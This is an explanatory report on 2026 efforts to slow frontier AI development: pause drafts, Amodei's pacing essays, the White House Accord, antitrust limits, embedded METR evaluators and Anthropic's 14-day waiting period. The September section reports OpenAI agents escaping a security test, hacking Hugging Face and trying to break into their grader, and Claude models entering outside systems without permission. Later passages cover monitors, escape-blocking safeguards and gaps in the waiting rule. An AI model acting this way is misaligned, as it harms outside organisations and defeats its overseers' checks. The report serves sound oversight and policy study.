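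Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein calls the history of arms control an inadequate model for AI. The INF Treaty, which was supposed to last indefinitely, ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations.

Civilian nuclear power may be a better comparison, because nuclear technology is also legal for some purposes and forbidden for others. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its experience suggests that continuous monitoring inside sensitive sites is politically possible, but is less useful for monitoring research that leaves no physical material behind.

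States have also agreed to limit only what they could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and the nuclear powers continued testing underground. A first AI agreement could likewise cover large training runs but not automated research. This would make it easier to verify, but would also give developers a strong reason to shift their effort to automated research.

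### Objections to the draft

The Internet Governance Project argued that an effective pause would involve worldwide surveillance of computing. The MIRI draft lends considerable support to that concern. It would require registering every cluster above 16 H100s, monitoring the jobs of some scientists, and banning the publication or teaching of certain research.

Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything. American inspectors already work permanently in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. Scher and colleagues also think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might have unrivalled power. Baker and colleagues suggest further protections, such as equipment that reveals only whether a party has complied, and a rule that several parties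 must approve any enforcement.

This answer works well for large data centres but less well for research. If algorithms keep improving, a limit on chips would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those, which is partly why their draft bans the research. The draft therefore protects the privacy of people's computers by restricting what scientists may study. Someone who fears government control could reasonably object to both the monitoring and the research restrictions.

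The draft's structure strengthens the Internet Governance Project's other objection, that nobody can force a powerful state to comply. The council needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection or formally find a violation, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each country would still have its own intelligence services and the routine monitoring of declared sites, and Baker and colleagues note that others could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating.

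If that failed, the draft would let a country attack the other's data centres without the council's prior approval. Between two nuclear powers, such a threat is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. The INF Treaty is a better model. It had no enforcer above the two superpowers either, and it worked for as long as each preferred compliance to a renewed race. A pause would also have to rest on each government preferring to comply as long as the other did, as in an assurance game. Verification would help by showing each that the other was still complying.

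The last objection is that a ban would push the work into secret military sites, where outside experts could not raise safety concerns. Scher and colleagues answer that a large project needs so many chips, so much power and so many employees that someone would probably notice or report it. They are less confident that small projects would be detected, and their table of methods shows why.

Secrecy would at least slow a project. Suppose a hidden laboratory can use only a tenth as much compute as an open one without being detected. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, the hidden laboratory could train the same model about 27 months after the open one. The delay would be longer if the hidden laboratory's researchers could not draw on published work, and shorter if automated researchers improved its algorithms faster.

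## September and October 2026: the call to slow down and the response

In June 2026 Anthropic argued only that the world should be able to slow AI development. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for actually slowing it, giving two reasons based on events that summer.

The first was that AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. METR's later assessment supports this for Anthropic. Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, but what Google DeepMind reported in October makes that less certain.

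The second reason was the OpenAI incident in July, when agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. They attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but he worries about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He thinks that within six to twelve months a group of them might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that period, so it is best read as an informed guess.

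*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the breach, thought the agents were chasing a high score and had no longer-term scheme. Badly designed rewards may be easier for developers to fix than hidden long-term goals, but a break-in at a company does the same damage either way.

Anthropic had similar, less severe problems. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

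Both companies then stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses as a first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

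More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already made a similar request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

### What an extra year or two would be for

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act coherently as agents and can deceive people, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He argues that if slowing down gave researchers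 even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

The bacteria comparison works for experiments that need a model capable of cheating, but less well for the 2023 letter, which also proposed using the pause to write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check. That work could have started without better models, and Amodei was asking for much the same thing three years later. His argument could also justify postponing a pause forever. If researchers learn more from more capable models, starting a year-long pause later will always look more useful, and nobody knows when the models will become too dangerous to study.

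In the few weeks of the August pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic added useful safeguards, but these mostly contain bad behaviour and don't remove its causes. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

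A longer slowdown would matter more for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model learned to pass such tests. A year of research might solve this problem or make little progress on it. Amodei's claim is plausible, but whether "greatly" is justified depends on how productive that research would be, which he does not estimate.

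The necessary slowdown depends on how soon models would reach a critical level. If that would take T months at full speed, gaining E extra months means cutting the average speed to T/(T + E) of full speed. With 12 months to go, gaining one year requires half speed, and gaining two requires a third. With three years to go, gaining one year requires three-quarters speed. Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, so half speed would return it to about its pace in 2024 and most of 2025, which few people thought slow at the time.

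### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, and the companies and governments involved need not take them strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic committed to alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company, check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models | Every frontier developer, with governments requiring it | Ongoing access for such a team, like that of employees |
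| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with government support where the law is an obstacle | Nothing |
| Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | The United States and other governments | Nothing |

The first step, the only one Anthropic took alone, doesn't slow development by itself. Evaluators can report that a company is moving recklessly, but the limits on pace are part of the second step. Amodei calls the first step the key to verification because it would make those limits checkable.

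According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the third step could begin with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such an agreement might build trust, but it would not affect how fast anyone trains models.

Amodei writes that developers could gain the time they need without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. If all the leading American companies slow down together, they may well keep their positions relative to one another. The lead over China is harder to preserve. If Chinese developers are L months behind and continue at full speed while everyone else slows to a fraction f of that speed, the Chinese developers catch up after L/(1 − f) months. By then, slowing down has given the slower group L extra months.

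With a six-month lead, the democracies could develop AI at half speed for a year or at three-quarters speed for two years before Chinese developers caught up, but either would gain only six months. A chip shortage or reliance on American advances might slow Chinese developers too. If neither does, gaining an extra year or two would require either a lead that long, which the democracies would have to use up entirely, or some success with the third step.

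### What the other companies said

Elon Musk of xAI responded on social media with "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Sam Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. According to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also agreed with Amodei. None of these responses included a date or a limit.

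Trent, who is hostile to the proposal, makes the familiar charge that it would protect Anthropic's position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar complaint in a kinder tone. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race, wanted governments to impose testing that it already did, and was not worried enough to delay its stock-market listing. These points are a good reason to distrust rules that Anthropic writes for the industry, but a weaker reason to reject slowing down, since a proposal can benefit its author and still be right.

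Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, asked in October whether Anthropic was behaving like a company that wanted to slow down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the conduct he questioned, including deals for $500 billion of computing and heavy internal spending on speeding up research. Calvin also objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because the bill seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a company from developing or deploying AI.

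Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated the call for pacing. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and listed costly safety measures it had taken, such as strong filters against biological misuse. The deals don't contradict the call to slow down, since chips can serve customers as well as research. But they make a long slowdown more expensive, because the company has to pay for the chips whether or not better models bring in more revenue. The bill is harder to reconcile with a plan whose second step needs the government's help.

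### The White House Accord

President Trump was at first unsympathetic to the argument, and on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his new name for AI.

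*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. A second internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outsider assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

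The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks seemed to regard the matter as more or less settled. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, said that trust and innovation do not conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned". He endorsed safety work but did not call for slower progress.

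None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. A company could double its training compute, or hand all its research to AI agents, and still comply as long as it monitored and audited the work. The accord might slow a company indirectly if an auditor found that a control had failed and the board held back a model until staff fixed the control. That would depend on how strict the auditor and the board were. The accord therefore contains a looser version of Amodei's first step and the safety standards from his second, without the limits on progress.

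Trump's later remarks were consistent with this. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He evidently came to accept some management of AI, but not a limit that could bind American companies while China carried on.

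### Official views in China

Chinese officials also expressed more concern during the autumn. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, went further that month in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

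The essay is mild evidence that some people close to the Chinese leadership fear losing control enough to prefer a joint pause to winning the race. But it does not offer to slow down, and it appeared in a party journal, whose editors have reasons to present China as responsible. American officials would also want to see whether Chinese developers changed their behaviour, and neither statement includes that information.

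### The antitrust problem

Even if every American developer wanted to slow down, agreeing to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Three companies can legally each decide on their own to train their next model six months later, but if they decide it together, they have agreed, like a cartel, to withhold a better product from their customers.

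Companies that agree to slow AI development may break US antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Court replied that companies cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. An AI pact would differ from the engineers' rule in many ways, but its defenders would have to make a similar argument.

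On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks weak based on what the leaders said in public, because courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement and companies may lawfully ask the government to regulate their industry. But even a weak lawsuit can deter companies from coordinating. Their lawyers might reasonably tell executives not to discuss training schedules with rivals, which a pacing agreement would have to cover.

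Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because they may have different work in mind. Two companies can probably exchange a method for catching rogue agents without violating antitrust law, but they risk violating it if they agree to release or train less.

The main argument for an exemption is that companies need to discuss specific limits before they can accept them, and won't do so if they might owe damages to every customer. The main argument against it is that four or five leading companies could use safety as a pretext for keeping prices high or shutting out newcomers. Those companies would also be the ones with the information needed to tell a safety measure from a commercial one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from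 the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would help companies exchange safety methods. It would help less with an agreement on pace, because customers can sue even if a regulator promises not to, and customers brought the September case. A law that set the limits would avoid most of the problem, since companies would not need to agree with one another to obey it. An exemption could also work if a public body approved each agreement, published it and set an end date. Both options need a government willing to act, and Trump had just told the companies to police themselves.

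### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's first step, which needed no one else's permission, was to give a team from METR access like that of employees. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that the team had begun work. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

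Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. In September, Amodei had said that the evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The ability to remove evidence still gives Anthropic some control over what readers learn, even if it leaves the conclusions alone. As a partial remedy, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material, so that readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

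Outside scrutiny proved useful even before METR published anything about Anthropic's incidents. A company may check its records more carefully when it has to give them to someone else. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found the fourth in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

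Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron. Karpf also expects money to weaken the evaluators' independence, because someone who earns a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn for the same work will eventually apply for a job there.

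Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team shows that the concern about the company capturing METR is realistic, although METR's published criticism suggests that this has not happened so far. METR's access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. A law could change that by requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators, and Amodei asks governments to require this of the other companies. In November OpenAI made its own voluntary arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

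Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that verification is the right aim yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy the safety methods that work, and outside scientists could check the evaluators' reasoning. Publishing evidence about automated research is hard to combine with commercial secrecy, because evidence that a company has sped up its research may also show rivals how to do the same.

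### What METR could establish

By 20 October, METR had published its first review of Anthropic's August risk report, under older and stricter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models' own misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

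In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment of a kind it has not noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it were wrong. If one of these claims is false, the risk may still be low if the others are true.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

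Their reason for agreeing will not hold for long. If there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and a 1% chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it, the overall risk is one in 2,000. If a more capable successor is just as likely to have such aims but would succeed 40% of the time, the risk rises to one in 50. An assessment that depends on weak abilities therefore needs repeating with each stronger model.

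The terms and results of METR's October review differ from those of its work on automated research, which it published on 5 November.

| | Review of misalignment risk, October | Assessment of faster research, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report, interviews and extensive internal data |
| What Anthropic could do | Block the review or redact any of it | Redact non-public information |
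| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR concluded | Risk was probably low, but the evidence could not rule out misalignment | Progress was probably about twice as fast |

METR had better access for its November assessment than for its October review, but Anthropic also removed more from the November assessment, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding. The October review is easier for outsiders to judge, even though METR knew less when writing it. In November METR could answer a harder question, but readers had to trust it more. Both times, METR could correct the impression given by Anthropic's public documents but could not order a change.

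## November 2026: Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

On 5 November, less than eight weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), drew attention to the contrast. According to METR, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, although according to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

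The doubling is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it appears, because most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's September essay, and he gave the acceleration as his first reason for writing it. A better test would be whether Anthropic changed its priorities afterwards. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

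On 18 November, around the time of Anthropic's stock-market debut, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to their newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

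The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's words and conduct conflict, but they would probably disagree about which it should change.

Amodei answers this kind of charge by arguing that a leading company has more influence over how others behave. He concedes a "real tension" in this strategy, since a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, he proposed a law to slow the field and listed what Anthropic was already doing on its own.

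### The law that Amodei proposed

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh describes its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or training inside the company. Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company whose models reached certain capability levels could not continue training or deploying them without matching gains in safety and security.

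The power to block training goes well beyond the voluntary White House Accord. It also goes beyond the draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, at least as its critic Nathan Calvin read it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

The waiting period is the most original part. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

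Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of work. AI companies have used models for years to write data filters and speed up the arithmetic on their chips, and he sees no harm in that. He calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A law that banned only the dangerous work would have to define how much human involvement is enough, and a company could meet almost any definition by having someone approve each step. A waiting period avoids this problem because it restricts when a company may use its newest model, regardless of the kind of research or how many people take part.

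Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and has to wait 60 days. Until 30 April, its researchers can still use the previous model to write filters and run experiments. If the law exempts safety work, as Anthropic's own version does, they can also have the new model look for security flaws or test ways of monitoring agents. From 30 April, they can use the new model to develop its successor.

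Such a rule also limits how often one model can help build the next. If each model needs help from the one before, a 60-day wait allows about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the research becomes. This matters most in an intelligence explosion, where each round of improvement would otherwise take less time than the last. The rule would not limit the size of each improvement, though, so a developer might respond by making fewer, larger ones.

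### Deciding which models have to wait

How well the waiting period works depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A developer has to wait after every minor update if the threshold is too low, and can make a great deal of progress without waiting if it is too high.

One possible measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI for a new yardstick of capability based on it. In its standard form:

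perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. A regulator could require a wait whenever perplexity falls by, say, 5%. Models cannot reach a perfect perplexity, which is an advantage over the many tests on which they have reached perfect scores.

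But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and much of what makes a model useful for research comes from post-training. A developer could turn a model into a far better agent without improving its perplexity. Developers also divide text into fragments in different ways, so a regulator would have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as the character, and use text that nobody had trained on.

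An index of benchmarks covers more of these skills but is less precise. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely depending on how it analysed largely the same scores, and Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests. Companies would have good reason to argue in court about every choice behind such an index.

A regulator could also measure directly how much the new model speeds up AI research, by giving the old and new models the same set of research problems and comparing the results. This would be closest to the purpose of the law. The test would require the new model to do a little of the work that the law forbids, but the evaluators could run it themselves and keep the results from the company's researchers.

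However capability is measured, the regulator has to choose which earlier model to compare each new model with. If a wait applies only when a model is at least 10% more capable than its predecessor, a company can make five successive 9% improvements and end up with a model 54% more capable without waiting. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, because the first two improvements together would exceed 10%.

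### How a company could evade the wait

Anthropic's own version of the rule covers the first 14 days after training, so a developer could get around it by using the model before training ends. Companies save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from near the end may be almost as capable as the finished one. Researchers could use that copy for weeks before the wait begins. The developer could also call the training complete, let the wait run, and go on improving the model through further post-training.

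The exemption for safety work leaves another gap. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably improves safety, but it also makes the agent a better researcher. Finding errors in the system that grades a model's answers likewise helps both safety and capabilities. Allowing such work would therefore advance capabilities to some extent, but forbidding all of it would keep the best model away from the research that the wait is supposed to help.

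A developer might also use the new model indirectly by training an older model on thousands of worked solutions that the new model wrote during permitted work, then using the older model for research. A good rule would have to cover the new model's output as well as the model itself.

Even so, an outside evaluator could check a wait more easily than a general pause on automated research. During a general pause, copies of a model doing forbidden research look much like copies serving customers. A new model usually has no customers yet during a wait, so the company can restrict access to a short list of safety and security staff and record every session, which makes use by anyone else easy to spot.

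The evaluators would still need to read some of the permitted sessions. If 2% of them were really capabilities research, evaluators who read a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognised it. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic and could do this, but they would need the kind of information about safety and capabilities work that Anthropic withheld when it dropped the check on its computing power.

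### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic chose a waiting period of 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law. The Straits Times attributes this choice to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, though he hopes to formalise them.

| Step | What Anthropic said it would do | What would end or reverse it |
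|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Not use a model that advances the frontier for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it; safety and security work may go ahead | Anthropic can drop the rule at any time, and says it may lengthen the wait |
| Next training run | Delay pretraining from November to January at the earliest | Ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
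| Staff | Move more than 100 people to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved | Anthropic can move them back |
| Releases | Hold back new frontier models from general release | Ends when Anthropic has better classifiers for detecting misuse |

Anthropic can reverse all four, but doing so would not recover the time it has already lost. Its next training run was late by 30 November, whereas the 14-day rule would not set Anthropic back until it finished a new model. The delay is therefore better evidence than the rule is that Anthropic will accept some loss.

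The staff moves may matter more than the waiting period or the delayed training run. Parekh reports that the dozens who moved first came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), and that the larger group includes several of Anthropic's most senior leaders in capabilities work. The MIRI researchers estimate that only a few hundred people across all the leading companies are critical to the most advanced models. Losing even a handful of them could slow capabilities research for months, unless AI systems can replace them. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the larger move, but nobody outside Anthropic has published how many people have changed jobs or for how long.

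Anthropic used the extra time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of them. The count does not measure how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

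Unlike the training delay, the 14-day wait has no test at the end, so Anthropic could meet its commitment without finding out anything in particular before it puts the model to work. The wait could still be long enough to discover some problems. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks, 30,000 test tasks would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one case, and a large group of agents could run that many in days. But finding and removing the cause could easily take longer than two weeks.

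The pause in releases protects the public from misuse but does little to slow research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures catch up. Anthropic's staff can still use the unreleased models, and after 14 days they can use them to build the next ones. However, Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which restricts research more directly.

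### How much time 14 days would gain

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström put a number on the benefit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude needs six more generations to become so capable that Anthropic can no longer stop it. With one wait per generation:

6 × 14 days = 84 days

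That is less than three months. He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits or builds up to be released afterwards. He calls these assumptions optimistic and thinks six generations may be far too many. With three, the gain would be 42 days.

The assumption that research stops during the wait is especially generous, because Anthropic's researchers and its previous model carry on. Suppose research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, the company does work that would have taken the new model only w/g days, so:

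delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

The table gives the delay per generation and, in brackets, the total over Häggström's six generations if g is the same every time.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day (8 in total) | 5 days (33 in total) |
| 1.5 times | 5 days (28 in total) | 20 days (120 in total) |
| 2 times | 7 days (42 in total) | 30 days (180 in total) |
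| 5 times | 11 days (67 in total) | 48 days (288 in total) |
| No research is possible without it | 14 days (84 in total) | 60 days (360 in total) |

Anthropic's pace roughly doubled over a year in which it trained several new models, so a single model probably speeds up research by much less than a factor of two. A 14-day wait therefore probably delays the next model by only a few days at present. Researchers can also spend the two weeks preparing experiments for the new model to run, which would reduce the delay further. But the delay grows as models contribute more to research, so the rule would have the largest effect in the situation that worries Amodei most.

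A waiting period also slows a company more if its development cycle is short. Fourteen days is about 23% of a two-month cycle and 8% of a six-month one. Even if all research stopped during the wait, a company with a two-month cycle would progress at 81% of its former speed, and one with a six-month cycle at 93%. With a 60-day wait, those speeds would be 50% and 75%.

After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been fairer. That is 94% of the original speed, close to the 93% that the waiting period implies for a six-month cycle. Häggström did not derive his figure this way, but it is reasonable if cycles are that long. If they shrink to two weeks, the same wait could halve the speed.

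The training delay has a larger effect, although Anthropic probably loses less than six weeks of progress. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace, a run that starts six weeks late can get about 24% more out of the same computing power. Anthropic's gain may be smaller because it has moved researchers to other work.

### The case for small steps

A company that tries a 14-day wait will learn things nobody can work out in advance, such as how many sessions fall between safety and capabilities research, or whether engineers unintentionally get around the restriction. It would be better to find these problems in a two-week experiment than in a 90-day law. But the company will learn much more if it lets outsiders see the results, and Anthropic's announcement does not depend on METR or anyone else checking the wait.

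The wait could also set a precedent. Amodei believes that good practices spread between AI companies, largely through hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account. A practice that helps with recruitment may also spread more easily than one that delays the next model. Other companies did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one, and legislators drew on those frameworks. Legislators could find it easier to require a waiting period if one company has already shown that it can work under one.

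Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day the essay appeared. This is only weak evidence that the precedent is working, because supporting guardrails requires much less of a company than adopting a waiting period.

Amodei also calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over China rarely exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

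Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the rise alongside growing criticism from AI safety researchers, whom Anthropic once counted among its closest allies. Shares can rise in one morning for many reasons, and a delay may set a company back in the race even if its shares go up. But a promise is more convincing when keeping it hurts the company, and there is no sign in the share price that this delay hurt Anthropic.

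### Too little, or too much to give away

Häggström objects more to Anthropic's choice than to the arithmetic. Amodei thinks the world needs a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one without assurance that competitors will do the same. Häggström replies that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

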